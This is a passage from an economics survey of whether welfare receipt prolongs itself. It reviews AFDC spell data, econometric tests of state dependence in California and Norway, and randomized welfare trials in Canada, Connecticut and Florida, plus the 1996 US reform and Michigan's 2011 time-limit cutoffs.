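| Employers' suspicion | A recent job and a reference | Employers reject equally skilled applicants who have long gaps, but less often where many good workers have gaps |
| Lost confidence | Early successes at work | Long-term recipients stop applying for jobs that they could get |
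| Easier repeat claims | Making first claims as easy as later ones | Past recipients return to benefits sooner, but leave as fast as first-time claimants |
| Eroding norms | A fall in the number of claimants large enough to restore the norm, through jobs or benefit cuts | People claim more when their neighbours do, and a temporary recession has lasting effects |
| Weaker upbringing | Making a child's failure more costly to the parents again | The effect appears a generation late, mainly in families that can afford to support their grown-up children |

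## How long people stay on benefits, and whether receipt prolongs itself

Most of the mechanisms proposed for a dependency trap imply that people who have been on benefits will be on them more often later than similar people who have not. Testing this takes data that follow the same families for years, because the share of households on welfare doesn't show how long each one stays. Martin Anderson, an economist who advised Ronald Reagan, saw that welfare reached about a tenth of American households year after year and concluded that it had created "a new caste" of people with little hope of breaking free. Duncan and Hoffman (1986), in *Welfare Dynamics and the Nature of Need*, point out that the share would be the same if every family on the rolls left within a year and another took its place.

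The Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which has followed the same American families since the late 1960s, found high turnover among welfare recipients. Between 1969 and 1978, 25 percent of Americans lived in a family that received some welfare in at least one year, counting food stamps and SSI as well as AFDC. Only 6.5 percent lived in a family that received welfare in six or more of the ten years, and 2.8 percent lived in a family that got at least half of its income from welfare in six or more years.

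### Short stays and long stayers

In 1983 Bane and Ellwood used this survey to measure spells, meaning unbroken periods on AFDC. They found that most new spells were short, but most of the families on the rolls at any moment were in long ones. ASPE's *Welfare Spell Dynamics* gives their later estimates for 1968 to 1988. All the figures are percentages.

| Group | 1–2 years on AFDC | 3–4 years | 5–7 years | 8 years or more |
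|---|---|---|---|---|
| New spells | 48.9 | 20.0 | 12.5 | 18.6 |
| Current recipients, by length of present spell | 14.2 | 14.7 | 15.3 | 55.8 |
| New recipients, by lifetime total | 36.5 | 18.6 | 16.0 | 29.0 |
| Current recipients, by lifetime total | 8.5 | 10.4 | 15.1 | 66.0 |

Duncan and Hoffman explain the contrast with an example they credit to Bane and Ellwood. A hospital ward has 13 beds. Twelve chronically ill patients stay all year, and the last bed takes a new patient every week. Over the year the ward treats 64 people, and 52 of them, or 81 percent, stay for one week. But on any given day, 12 of the 13 patients, or 92 percent, are there for the whole year, so a visitor would wrongly conclude that short stays are rare.

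People can therefore cite the same survey to argue either that welfare helps people through temporary hardship or that it mostly supports long-term recipients. Duncan and Hoffman think that new recipients are the right group for judging dependency, and current recipients for judging where the money goes. That seems right if the question is what usually follows a first claim, but an official deciding what to do about the families now on the rolls is dealing with long-term recipients. Ellwood estimated that 24 percent of recipients accounted for 56 percent of all the years people spent on AFDC.

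Counting single spells also makes welfare careers look shorter than they are. *Welfare Recipiency and Welfare Recidivism* cites studies in which 20 to 40 percent of those who left AFDC later returned. When repeat spells are added together, 29 percent of new recipients can expect to spend eight years or more on AFDC, whereas 19 percent of single spells last that long. *Duration of Public Assistance Receipt* (Sandefur and Cook, 1997) reports the sociologist Kathryn Edin's finding that some women who had left for work returned because their entry-level jobs had not led to better ones.

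Annual data, by contrast, can overstate how long people stay on benefits, because a family that gets one cheque in November and another in February counts as a two-year recipient. Bane and Ellwood ignored years in which a family received less than $250, which removes some of these cases. Fitzgerald's *The Effects of the Marriage Market and AFDC Benefits on Exit Rates* (1989) used a survey from the mid-1980s that recorded receipt month by month. About a third of spells ended within six months, and about 40 percent lasted two years or more. Monthly data still show the same broad pattern, however. ASPE gives lifetime totals from a survey of younger people, in which 42 percent of all recipients spent two years or less on AFDC and 35 percent spent more than five. Among those on the rolls at any given time, 76 percent would spend more than five.

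Monthly data also changed the account of how people leave AFDC. In the annual data, marriage ended 35 percent of AFDC spells, and a rise in the mother's earnings ended only 21 percent. *Slipping into and out of Poverty* (Bane and Ellwood, 1983) found that 60 percent of poverty spells ended when the head of the family earned more, so AFDC looked unusually hard to leave through work. But in Sandefur and Cook's monthly data, between 40 and 50 percent of exits from AFDC came with a new or continuing job, and only 5 or 6 percent with marriage. Annual data probably missed many women who took a job and returned to AFDC within the year.

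Long-term recipients already differed from other recipients before their first payment. ASPE expected 63 percent of women who started on AFDC with less than nine years of schooling to spend five years or more on it in total, compared with 24 percent of those who had finished high school. The figure was 43 percent for women who had never married and 23 percent for those who had married. These gaps show that length of stay was partly predictable from the start, but they don't rule out a trap, since receiving benefits may prolong some people's stays more than others'.

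### What a falling exit rate can hide

The longer a family has been on AFDC, the less likely it is to leave in the next month. Either a trap or sorting can produce this pattern, which economists call duration dependence. Sorting produced it in the invented group of 100 claimants, whose exit rate fell from 30 to 19 percent over three years. About 43 people are left after that, and 36 of them were in poor health from the start. The rate eventually settles near 10 percent, which was always the chance of leaving for people in poor health. Each person's chance stayed the same throughout, but a researcher who couldn't see anyone's health would report that the chance of leaving had dropped by two-thirds.

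Sorting across the caseload as a whole can also make welfare seem to be getting harder to leave. Between 1993 and 1996, the share of AFDC families whose current spell had lasted five years or less fell from 81 to 78 percent. ASPE points out that the number of families on AFDC was also falling. With fewer new families joining and those with the best prospects leaving first, the remaining families were bound to be longer-term recipients on average.

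Statisticians can adjust for schooling, age, children and other measured differences between recipients, and can allow for unmeasured ones by assuming a few hidden types of people with different chances of leaving. The American studies that did this reached conflicting results. Bane and Ellwood found that people became less likely to leave AFDC the longer they had been on it, while O'Neill, Bassi and Wolf found no significant relationship. Sandefur and Cook followed young people from their teens or early twenties into their late twenties and thirties, and concluded that the chance of leaving for good fell with time on AFDC, even after adjusting for both kinds of difference.

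Later writers disagree about even a single study by the economist Rebecca Blank. Fitzgerald read an early version as showing no strong duration dependence. Sandefur and Cook called the published version mixed because it found one group with a very low chance of leaving that rose slowly over time, and another whose chance of leaving was more affected by time on the programme.

Researchers disagree partly because data covering only one spell per person provide little evidence about whether a trap exists. Recipients may differ in unobserved ways that affect their chances of leaving, and many mixes of such people could produce the same falling exit rate, with or without a trap. The answer therefore depends on which mix the researcher assumes. *Welfare Recipiency and Welfare Recidivism* found more informative evidence: exit rates rose at first and fell only later. If each person's chance of leaving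 stayed constant, the overall rate could not rise, because those most likely to leave tend to leave first. At least some recipients must therefore have become more likely to leave during the early months.

### Separating the person from the past

To do better, researchers need to see the same people go on and off benefits several times. The usual model works in periods, such as months or years. Let *y*ₜ be 1 if a person receives benefits in period *t*, and 0 if not. Then

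*y*ₜ = 1 if λ*y*ₜ₋₁ + β*x*ₜ₋₁ + α + εₜ > 0, and 0 otherwise.

Here *x* stands for recorded characteristics such as age, schooling and children. The term α is an unrecorded personal effect that does not change over time, such as poor health or a dislike of claiming. The term ε covers chance events in a single period, such as losing a job. The number λ measures state dependence. If it is zero, receiving benefits last period makes no difference to whether the same person receives them now.

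An invented example shows what goes wrong if researchers leave out α. Suppose 100 healthy people each have a 10 percent chance of being on benefits in any month, and 100 sick people each have a 60 percent chance. Receiving benefits one month doesn't change anyone's chance of receiving them the next, so there is no state dependence. In the first month, 10 healthy and 60 sick people receive benefits. We should expect 1 of those 10 and 36 of those 60 to receive them again in the second month, which is 37 out of 70, or 53 percent. Of the 130 people who were off benefits in the first month, we should expect 9 healthy and 24 sick people to receive them in the second, or 25 percent. Past receipt seems to roughly double the chance of receipt, but the whole difference comes from health.

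The model is meant to move those 28 points from λ to α, but it won't move all of them if the researcher treats people's starting status as random. Of the 70 people on benefits in the first month, 60 are sick, so a person's starting status tells us a lot about her α. If the researcher ignores this, some of the effect of sickness will be attributed to past receipt. Econometricians call this the initial-conditions problem.

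James Heckman's solution is to add a separate equation for the first period, in which being on benefits at the start depends on α, and to estimate it together with the rest. Jeffrey Wooldridge turned the problem round. He let the personal effect depend on the starting point:

α = γ₀ + γ₁*y*₀ + γ₂*x̄* + *a*.

Here *y*₀ is receipt in the first period, *x̄* is the person's average characteristics over the years, and *a* is what remains of the personal effect. This method is easier to compute, and in panels of reasonable length the two methods give similar results. Both require the researcher to assume how the hidden differences are distributed, usually as a bell curve. A third method, the conditional logit, avoids that assumption by comparing only histories in which the personal effect cancels out.

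### California, 1100 against 1010

The largest application of the conditional logit to American welfare is Chay, Hoynes and Hyslop's *A Non-Experimental Analysis of “True” State Dependence in Monthly Welfare Participation Sequences*. They used California's administrative records to follow 62,040 families for 32 months after they came onto AFDC between 1988 and 1991. Earlier studies had fewer than 1,000 recipients. Following each family from the month it entered AFDC largely avoids the initial-conditions problem.

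The method is easiest to see with four months. Write 1 for a month on AFDC and 0 for a month off. The histories 1100 and 1010 both start on, end off, and contain two months on. In the first, the months on are together, and in the second they are apart. Suppose that a certain mother has a chance *p* of staying on after a month on, and a chance *q* of coming on after a month off. Given that she starts on AFDC, the chance of 1100 is *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), and the chance of 1010 is (1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *p*). Dividing one by the other gives

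*p*(1 − *q*) / [*q*(1 − *p*)] = *e*^γ.

In this model γ has the same role as λ above. The mother's personal effect multiplies the odds of staying on and the odds of coming on by the same factor, so it cancels out. If receipt last month makes no difference, *p* equals *q*, and the two histories are equally common whatever her personal effect. If 1100 is more common, receipt last month raises the chance of receipt this month.

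In California, families' months on AFDC were far more often consecutive than scattered. For instance, 3,146 families were on AFDC in the first month, off it in the last, and on it for three months in all. Without state dependence, about 7 of them would have had their three months in a row, but 3,036 did. The estimate of γ for the whole sample was 5.84, which means odds of more than 300 to 1.

Chay and colleagues warn against reading this as overwhelming evidence for a trap. A person who is on welfare at noon is almost certain to be on it at one o'clock. The shorter the interval, the more likely a person's status is to match that of the previous period, whether or not there is a trap. Most reasons for needing welfare last longer than a month, and so do most spells, so monthly data will show strong dependence on the previous month in almost any welfare system.

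They therefore used a stricter test, devised by the econometrician Gary Chamberlain, of whether receipt two months ago still matters once last month's is known. It allows each family its own chances of coming onto benefits and of staying on them, and needs at least six months of data. The histories 101000 and 100100, where 1 is a month on benefits and 0 a month off, both begin with a month on and a month off, end with two months off, and contain two separate months on. The break between those months lasts one month in the first history and two in the second. If only last month mattered, the two histories would be equally common. Chay and colleagues estimate a second-order coefficient of 0.648, which makes the history with the shorter break about 1.9 times as likely. The result was similar across racial groups, ages and family sizes, and they conclude that duration dependence exists at the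 individual level.

The histories of the families behind this result suggest a less dramatic reading. One group of 352 families spent 11 of the 32 months on AFDC, in two spells, with at least the first two months on and the last two off. There are 171 possible histories of this kind. If a family's chance of being on AFDC depended only on whether it was on AFDC the month before, all 171 would be equally likely, and about 56 of the families would have had a one-month break between spells or a second spell lasting one month. In fact, 195 did. The nine other groups in the comparison, whose families also had two spells each, show the same kind of excess.

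A one-month break could mean that a mother found a job and lost it within weeks, or that she sent in a form late. Fitzgerald counted one-month gaps as continued receipt to limit the effect of such administrative interruptions. Chay and colleagues describe no such correction, so paperwork may account for part of what they found. When they grouped the months into quarters, which hides most short breaks, the second-order coefficient fell to 0.149. In half-yearly data it was −0.053, too close to zero to distinguish from no effect. A real effect that lasted only a month or two would also shrink in this way, so the decline is consistent with either explanation.

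The method has two other limitations. It doesn't account for changes in a family's circumstances, such as a new job, although Chay and colleagues did check that the number of small children changed similarly in the groups they compared. It also can't use families who were on AFDC in all 32 months, the group that most worries critics of welfare. There were 13,355 of these families, more than a fifth of the sample. Their months on and off AFDC can be arranged in only one order, so there is no other order to compare it with.

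### Norway, by the month and by the year

If the interval matters so much, a good model of monthly behaviour should also give the right answer for a year. *Time Aggregation and State Dependence in Welfare Receipt* (Bhuller, Brinch and Königs, 2016) checked this with Norwegian records. Norway's main welfare benefit goes to people who can't otherwise cover their living costs. It is supposed to be temporary but has no fixed time limit. The records cover 30,899 people who turned 18 in January of a year between 1993 and 1998, and follow them for up to eleven years. Norwegians generally can't claim before 18, so the data include their welfare histories from the beginning.

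Bhuller and colleagues began with the standard model and Wooldridge's correction. They estimated that the average person in the sample had a 14.0 percent chance of being on benefits in a given month if she had been on them the month before, and a 1.4 percent chance if she had not. The difference, 12.6 percentage points, is the estimated effect of the previous month's receipt. About three-quarters of Norwegian recipients of working age are still on the benefit a month later. The model's 14.0 percent is lower because it is an average over everyone in the sample, including the many people unlikely ever to claim.

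If only last month matters, these chances also determine what happens later. For someone with exactly these chances, the effect of one month on benefits is 12.6 points after one month, 1.6 after two, 0.2 after three and effectively zero after a year. Bhuller and colleagues also got zero after a year when they did the calculation for the whole sample. But when they estimated the same model from year to year, using only the December records for the same people and years, they found a one-year effect of 4.9 points rather than zero.

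The annual version also failed, because it implied an effect of 1.5 points after two years, while a model estimated directly on every second December gave 3.5. The definition of a recipient mattered even more. The effect from one year to the next was about 5 points when recipients were defined as people on benefits in December, and 15.7 when they were defined as people who had received anything during the calendar year. Under the second definition, one short spell from December to January makes a person a recipient in both years.

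Chay and colleagues found that state dependence gets weaker as the intervals get longer, whereas Bhuller and colleagues report that it gets stronger, but the two results conflict less than they seem to. Any effect that fades will look smaller over a year than over a month, and it did in Norway too. Bhuller and colleagues showed that it shrinks much less than the monthly model implies, so more than the previous month's benefit receipt must matter.

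The preferred model therefore takes more of a person's benefit history into account. The chance of staying on benefits depends on how long the current spell has lasted, and the chance of coming onto them depends on how long the person has been off. Both can also depend on how many earlier spells the person has had. The model also allows a person to have one hidden tendency to come onto benefits and a different one to stay on them.

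In this model, someone who first received benefits last month has a 37.3 percent chance of being on them this month, compared with 0.3 percent for someone who has never received them. This difference of 37 percentage points is much larger than the standard model gave. After twelve months, the chances are 6.3 and 1.3 percent. If 100 average young Norwegians spent a month on benefits, about 6 would be on them a year later, and about 5 of those would not have been otherwise. The relative increase is large, but the trap is weak because about 94 of the 100 would be off benefits.

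The trap may be stronger for people who don't leave quickly. Someone in the second month of a spell on benefits is about 5 percentage points more likely to stay on than in the first month, and after five months the difference is 15 points or more. People who leave are also about 7 points more likely to return in their first month off benefits than they would be after six months off.

A single past spell on benefits has a small but lasting effect. It raises the chance of starting a new spell in any month from 0.3 to about 1.1 percent. At those monthly rates, someone who has claimed once has about a 12 percent chance of claiming again within a year, compared with a 3.5 percent chance of claiming for someone who never has. Second and later spells add almost nothing to this effect, and past spells have little effect on how long people stay once they return.

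Even the best model, which includes the longer memory, can't fully explain how strongly Norwegians' benefit histories are linked from year to year. Bhuller and colleagues used it to simulate benefit histories, then applied a simpler annual model to both the simulated and the real ones. The simpler model is known to be wrong, but its error should be the same in both cases if the simulation is accurate. The estimated effect was 10.5 points in the real data and 4.1 points in the simulated data. It was only 0.5 points when they simulated histories without the longer memory, so including that memory is a big improvement.

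The true trap may be no bigger than 5 points. The model allows for personal traits that last all ten years and for bad luck that lasts a month, but for hardly anything in between, apart from recorded changes such as having a small child. If an eighteen-month depression kept someone on benefits until it ended, the model would have to treat some of that time as an effect of the benefits themselves. Problems like this could easily explain the missing persistence, and they could also explain part of the 5 points.

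### Comparing countries

Researchers have estimated similar models for Britain, Germany, Sweden and Canada, nearly always with annual data, but comparing their estimates is risky because the studies define benefit receipt differently. The British and German studies mostly use surveys that record whether people are on benefits at the time of the interview, while the Swedish and Canadian ones count anyone who received a payment during the year. In Norway, the choice between these two definitions alone moved the estimate from about 5 points to 15.7. A Swedish estimate could therefore be three times as high as a British one even if people in both countries behaved the same way.

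The British evidence also shows that the annual estimates depend heavily on people who never left benefits. In an early version of their work on Britain, Lorenzo Cappellari and Stephen Jenkins dropped everyone whose spell had run unbroken from one interview to the next, and the estimated state dependence fell substantially, according to Bhuller and colleagues. Annual models therefore probably pick up mostly long single spells, and much less of people leaving benefits and being drawn back.

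Some studies in Norway, Sweden and Germany that followed individual spells on benefits month by month also found that the chance of leaving depends on how long the spell has already lasted, so the pattern isn't limited to American welfare. But these countries differ in how much they pay and what they require of recipients, and the existing estimates don't show whether more generous systems keep people on benefits longer.

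### What a positive estimate leaves open

If the 5 points are right, being on benefits leads to being on benefits later, but we couldn't tell how from that figure alone. Lost skills, suspicious employers, lost confidence and easier repeat claims would all raise λ, and so would a habit of turning to the welfare office.

The detailed Norwegian results narrow the possible explanations a little. A first spell on benefits makes later claims more likely, but further spells add hardly anything, and people who come back don't stay much longer. We would expect this pattern if a first claim makes later ones easier, and Bhuller and colleagues likewise suggest that stigma or the effort of finding out how to claim may explain it. If each spell weakened a person's will to work, a third or fourth spell should leave them more reliant on benefits than one did.

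The fall in exit rates within a spell is harder to interpret. It could come from discouragement or employers' doubts. Loss of skills is a less likely cause, because most of the fall happens in the first five months, when few people have had time to forget much. Spells may also differ for the same person. Someone may claim once to cover a month's rent and again because her marriage has ended, and the second spell would be longer for reasons that were there when it started. The models allow for hidden differences between people, but not for differences between one person's spells.

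Sandefur and Cook acknowledge that their data contain no measure of how employers reacted to applicants or how hard recipients looked for work. Few studies of spells have such information. June O'Neill and her colleagues came closer in 1984 by examining whether time on AFDC changed women's sense of control over their lives and how far they looked ahead. They found "nothing to indicate" that AFDC caused significant changes in women's sense of control, and no effect on how far they looked ahead. Other researchers had found that changes in pay and employment did affect these measures, so the measures were evidently sensitive to a person's circumstances. This is better evidence against psychological dependency than any figure on spell lengths, although a survey scale may miss a gradual loss of confidence in looking for work.

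Duncan and Hoffman went further in 1986, arguing that because most people leave welfare soon, any effect it has on dependence must be weak. That is probably true for the typical recipient, but welfare could still trap the three in ten new recipients who would spend eight years or more on AFDC. The short stays of the others are no evidence about whether it does.

According to Chay and colleagues, the ideal study would assign people to welfare at random and then track what they did in later years. Governments have rarely been willing to do this, but some have randomly varied the terms for leaving welfare. Canada, for example, offered a randomly chosen group of recipients a supplement to their earnings if they left welfare for full-time work.

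## What happened when benefits were made conditional, limited or withdrawn

Canada's offer was temporary, which makes it a better test of a dependency trap than most reforms. If years on benefits wear away people's skills, confidence or habit of working, a year or two in a job should leave some of them better able to stay in work after the offer ends. If benefits simply pay people not to work, those who took jobs should go back to benefits when the old terms return. Researchers can't easily separate these explanations by studying a permanent reform, because the new rules are still in force when they look for a lasting effect.

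### Canada's temporary supplement

The Self-Sufficiency Project (SSP) recruited single parents in British Columbia and New Brunswick, about 95 percent of them women, who had been on welfare for at least a year. Between November 1992 and February 1995, it randomly assigned 2,858 of them to a group that was offered an earnings supplement and 2,826 to a control group that was not. According to Card and Hyslop's *Estimating the Effects of a Time-Limited Earnings Subsidy for Welfare-Leavers* (2005), a parent with the offer had one year to leave welfare for a job of at least 30 hours a week. If she did, she could draw the supplement in any month she worked full time over the next three years, and she could return to welfare in between. If she missed the deadline, she lost the offer for good.

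The supplement was half the gap between her pay and a benchmark, which in New Brunswick began at $2,500 a month. In 1994, a mother there with one child could get up to $712 a month from welfare or $867 from a full-time job at the minimum wage, so she gained $155 by working, or about a dollar an hour. The supplement added $817, which raised the gain to $972 before tax.

Although the reward was large, only 34 percent of the parents who were offered it met the deadline. Even so, by the fifteenth month the offered group's welfare rate was 14 percentage points lower than the control group's, and employment had risen by about as much. Card and Hyslop note that other recent American reform experiments had produced smaller effects. The gap then closed, as the percentages on welfare below show.

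| Months after the lottery | Control group | Everyone with the offer | Took up the supplement | Did not take it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 83.7 | 72.4 | 39.1 | 89.4 |
| 24 | 73.0 | 63.3 | 26.5 | 82.1 |
| 36 | 65.4 | 58.8 | 27.6 | 74.8 |
| 48 | 56.7 | 53.5 | 29.3 | 65.9 |
| 69 | 45.0 | 45.0 | 25.4 | 55.0 |

The parents who took up the supplement differed from the start from those who didn't. Of those who took it up, 57 percent had finished high school and 32 percent already had a job, compared with 40 and 11 percent of those who didn't. Without a control group, a researcher would probably have compared the two groups despite these differences and credited the supplement with a 30-point drop in welfare use.

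Economists usually call the SSP result a fade-out because the gap between the two groups closed, which happened mainly because the control group's share on welfare fell faster than the offered group's. Some parents in the offered group did quit their jobs and return to welfare, but the group's share on welfare kept falling. The control group consisted of long-term recipients with no special offer, and 55 percent of them were off welfare less than six years later. So the supplement mostly got people off welfare sooner than they would have left anyway, and this gave them no visible advantage by the end.

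If lost skills had kept these parents on welfare, the extra work should have raised their wages. But between 60 and 80 percent of the extra jobs paid within a dollar of the minimum wage, and wages in month 52 were about the same in both groups. This is a weak test, because by then the offer had added an average of only 0.28 years of work per person. At the peak, about one parent in seven was working because of the offer, so the parents it moved into work gained at most about two years each on average. The parents already had about seven years of work experience, and Card and Hyslop cite evidence that a few more months would raise such workers' wages by only 1 or 2 percent.

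The deadline also raised the peak effect. A mother in her eleventh month had good reason to take any full-time job, even one she meant to leave, because it made her eligible for up to $29,412 over three years. Some parents seem to have done this, since returns to welfare were relatively high soon after the deadline. Card and Hyslop estimate that about half of the peak effect came from this one-time incentive, and there was little reason to expect that half to last.

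### Was the control group still a fair comparison?

During the trial, British Columbia introduced a major reform that made it harder to stay on welfare, and New Brunswick later changed its system too. Riddell and Riddell (2016) argue in *When Can Experimental Evidence Mislead?* that these changes spoiled the comparison.

Suppose, for example, that the control group and the group offered the supplement each have 100 people on welfare, 40 of whom are ready for a job, and that the supplement gets 20 of those 40 off welfare. The government then tightens the rules, and half of the job-ready people still on welfare leave, which is 20 people in the control group and 10 in the offered group. The gap between the groups shrinks from 20 people to 10, so half of the supplement's effect seems to have disappeared, although nobody who took it has gone back on welfare.

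New Brunswick also had a second welfare-to-work programme, which control group members joined more often than parents who had the offer. Even so, a 6-point gap in welfare use remained there in month 54, by which time the gap in British Columbia had closed.

Parents joined the trial at different dates, so the reforms reached them at different stages. Riddell and Riddell used those differences to estimate what would have happened if the rules had stayed the same, and concluded that a temporary supplement can have lasting effects on work and welfare use. They stood by the reassessment in *Interpreting Experimental Evidence in the Presence of Postrandomization Events* (2020). This kind of estimate needs more assumptions than a plain comparison of the two groups, but once the rules had changed, the plain comparison no longer measured the supplement's effect under the original rules.

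A companion trial in British Columbia made the offer to people who had just come onto welfare, and they had to stay on it through a waiting period to qualify. Card and Hyslop (2009), in *The Dynamic Effects of an Earnings Subsidy for Long-Term Welfare Recipients*, found that the offer raised welfare use in the first year and lowered it over the next five. Here too, part of the effect outlasted the payments, though it shrank over time. It seems likely that a temporary push into work has some effect after it ends, and that the equal figures in month 69 don't fully reflect this.

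### Three years of coaching, twenty years of higher pay

The strongest evidence that people can get stuck on welfare, and can later get off it, comes from a smaller part of the Canadian project. In New Brunswick, the organisers randomly gave some parents the supplement alone and others the supplement with up to three years of one-to-one job coaching, a version called SSP Plus. *A Helping Hand Goes a Long Way* (Bobonis, Bonikowska and colleagues, 2026) followed both groups through tax records for twenty years.

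Parents offered coaching earned 20 to 27 percent more a year over that period than parents with the supplement alone. In 2010 Canadian dollars, the difference was about $1,600 to $2,600 a year in the first decade and about $2,800 a year well into the second. The group offered coaching also had a full-time employment rate 4.5 to 7.4 percentage points higher for up to twelve years, and a rate of welfare receipt 4.8 to 11 percentage points lower throughout the first decade.

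The coaching seems to have worked by getting people better jobs. The coached group looked for work more during the programme, and in the first 18 months they were more likely to leave one job for another. Their new jobs paid about 8 or 9 percent more an hour, and they later tended to work for firms that paid better overall. Parents who received only the supplement mostly took jobs near the minimum wage, so time off welfare may matter less than the jobs people find when they leave it.

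This result is hard to reconcile with the view that long-term recipients differ from other people only in fixed ways, such as poor health or little schooling. If that were so, three years of help would not have changed the next seventeen years. The result is consistent with the idea that recipients had lost confidence, and the programme did aim at psychological barriers as well as practical ones. But it doesn't show that welfare had caused the lack of confidence, because a coach might help a poor single mother who had never claimed benefits just as much.

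### Connecticut, and the women who earned less

American states tried harsher terms. Connecticut's Jobs First programme limited benefits to 21 months, unless officials granted an exemption or an extension, and required most recipients to look for work. It also let recipients keep their whole grant during that time as long as they earned less than the federal poverty line. In 1996 and early 1997, evaluators randomly assigned 2,396 cases in two welfare offices to these rules and 2,407 to the old AFDC rules.

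Bitler, Gelbach and Hoynes (2006), in *What Mean Impacts Miss*, compared women under the new rules with the control group, before and after the time limit could first apply. In the first seven quarters, the new rules raised average income by $294 a quarter, or 12 percent, but $212 of that was extra welfare and food stamps. Over the next nine quarters, the women under the new rules received $98 a quarter less in benefits than the control group, and their income was about the same. In an average quarter, the share of women with any earnings was 7.7 percentage points higher under the new rules before the limit and 6.6 points higher afterwards, but the increase in average earnings was small enough to have been chance.

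A calculation with the programme's own figures suggests why. In 1997 a mother of two had a grant of $543 a month, and her poverty line was $1,111. If she earned $800, the old rules left her about $25 of the grant, while Jobs First left her all of it, which gave her a good reason to start work. But if she earned $1,200, she would be over the line and lose the whole grant. If she then cut her earnings to $1,100, she would have $1,643 in all, for less work. Any mother of two earning between $1,111 and $1,654 could raise her total income by cutting her earnings to just below the line.

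To see whether women responded in both ways, Bitler and colleagues ranked the women in each group by earnings and compared those at the same rank. At the bottom, earnings did not differ, since many women earned nothing under either set of rules. In the middle, women under Jobs First earned more. Near the top, they earned less until the time limit took effect, so the average had combined gains with losses.

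Comparing ranks doesn't show how many women changed their behaviour, because some may have swapped places. Kline and Tartari (2016), in *Bounding the Labor Supply Responses to a Randomized Welfare Experiment*, narrowed the range of possible answers. They assumed that if a woman would choose a $1,200 job without welfare under the old rules, changing the welfare rules gives her no reason to choose a different job without welfare. So if fewer women are off welfare and earning above the poverty line under the reform, some must have cut their earnings to qualify for welfare.

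By that reasoning, the reform led at least a fifth of the women who would otherwise have earned more than the poverty line to reduce their earnings, according to Microeconomic Insights' summary, *Did welfare reform lead some American families to work less?* It also led at least 32 percent of the women who would otherwise have worked for low pay and not claimed welfare to claim it. At most 14 percent of the women who would otherwise have been on welfare left it because of the reform.

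This is the kind of argument Murray made, but it rests on data rather than on his imagined couple, Harold and Phyllis. Women who could have earned more kept their earnings down because the rules made them better off that way, and withdrawing benefits more gradually would probably have prevented much of this. There is no sign that earning less became a habit, although the trial followed the women for only about two years after the limit began to apply.

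### Families that saved their months

A time limit gives each family a fixed number of months of benefits. How much the limit matters depends on the age of the youngest child, because eligibility ends when that child turns 18. Under a five-year limit, a mother whose youngest is 15 loses nothing, since she could claim for only three more years. A mother whose youngest is 3 has five years of benefits to spread over fifteen. If she claims during a bad month now, she may have nothing left for a worse one later. So if recipients plan ahead, families with young children should claim less as soon as the limit is announced, years before anyone runs out.

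Grogger and Michalopoulos (2003), in *Welfare Dynamics under Time Limits*, tested this prediction with a randomised trial in Florida, the Family Transition Program. As predicted, the effects were generally larger for families with younger children. They estimate that the time limit would have reduced welfare receipt by 16 percent without other changes in the programme that encouraged people to stay on welfare. Grogger (2004), in *Time Limits and Welfare Use*, found the same age pattern in national survey data, and found that anticipation of the limits had reduced welfare use by 6 to 7 percent.

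People in the Canadian trials behaved in a similar way. According to NBER's *Welfare Recipients Respond to Complex Incentives*, long-term recipients hurried into jobs before the deadline, and the offer to new claimants raised the share of them on welfare by 2 to 3 percentage points near the end of the waiting period. Some new claimants seem to have stayed on welfare a few months longer to qualify for three years of supplements.

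These results count against the claim that welfare makes people passive, or that recipients live only for the present, because turning down money this month on account of a child being three years old takes some foresight. They also weaken Glen Cain's objection that Murray treated poor people as rational only in the short run, since some recipients evidently look years ahead. General pressure from caseworkers to leave welfare would not obviously produce the pattern by child's age.

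These results don't completely rule out psychological dependency. The 16 percent reduction could have come from a minority who planned carefully, while other recipients ignored the limit. A woman may also manage her benefits shrewdly and still believe, wrongly, that no employer would hire her.

### The 1996 law and the boom

After 1996, time limits, work requirements and penalties for breaking the rules applied across the country. AFDC had reached more than 7 in 10 children in poor families. *Childhood Welfare Exposure and Economic Outcomes for Adult Daughters and Sons* (Hartley, Lamarche and Ziliak, 2025) reports that two decades later, TANF reached just over 2 in 10. More single mothers went to work in the same period.

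Researchers have found it very hard to determine how much of this the law caused. Every state replaced AFDC within a short time, which left no unreformed state for comparison. The economy was also in its strongest expansion for decades, and Congress had expanded the Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up low wages by as much as 40 cents per dollar earned for the lowest earners.

Hartley and colleagues attribute much of the early fall in caseloads to the economic boom. Grogger estimates that another 12 to 13 percent of the fall in the late 1990s came from families saving their limited months of benefits for later. His estimate excludes the effects of people reaching a time limit, and of work requirements and penalties. Bobonis and colleagues describe a consensus that the tax credit brought many single mothers into work, but note that the economist Henrik Kleven challenged it in 2024, arguing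 that the welfare reforms account for much of the increase that others had attributed to the credit. If Kleven is right, more of the rise in employment came from the new rules and less from better pay, which would support Mead's view more than Ellwood's.

The late 1990s were an especially poor test of Mead and Wilson's disagreement over what poor people would do in a boom. Plentiful jobs and new work requirements arrived together, so each man could claim that the result supported his view.

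The number of families on TANF never recovered from its initial fall, even in later recessions, so the 1990s boom can't be what kept it low. But a small caseload doesn't mean that the missing families are working. Al-Chanati and Husted (2021) point out in *Cutoff from Support* that governments did not raise grants in line with prices, and that states moved the money elsewhere. The share of funds spent on cash for families fell from about 70 percent in 1996 to about 20 percent by the time they wrote. A family that once stayed on AFDC for years may have left TANF because it offered so little.

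The evidence on incomes is also mixed. The economists Rebecca Blank and Robert Schoeni, cited by Bitler and colleagues, compared family incomes before and after the law, adjusting for need. Incomes had risen except at the very bottom of the distribution, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate the law's effects from those of the boom. The exception matters because the law's critics were most worried about families who lost their benefits and found no work. Researchers call mothers in this position "disconnected".

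### Ten thousand families in Michigan

In autumn 2011, Michigan tightened its time limits and applied them retroactively. More than 10,000 families already over the limit lost their benefits immediately, and another 30,000 reached it over the following five years. Al-Chanati and Husted compared the families cut off immediately with families in the same programme who still had months left. They call the work preliminary, but it avoids the main difficulty in studying the 1996 reform, because no economic boom or new tax credit coincided with Michigan's change.

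Losing benefits raised the share of single mothers with formal work by about 4 percentage points, from a base of 25 percent. Earnings rose by an average of about $500 a year, roughly one month of the maximum benefit for a family of three ($492). After the cut, 60 percent of the families had no formal earnings. Among those who worked, even gains near the top of the range were smaller than the benefits lost.

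State earnings records leave out babysitting, cleaning and other work for cash, so the true loss of income was probably somewhat smaller. Mothers also had no time to prepare. Al-Chanati and Husted found that families who were warned before their months ran out were earning significantly more three years later than those who lost their benefits unexpectedly. They treat this comparison as only suggestive, and families who had kept some months in reserve may have had better prospects to begin with.

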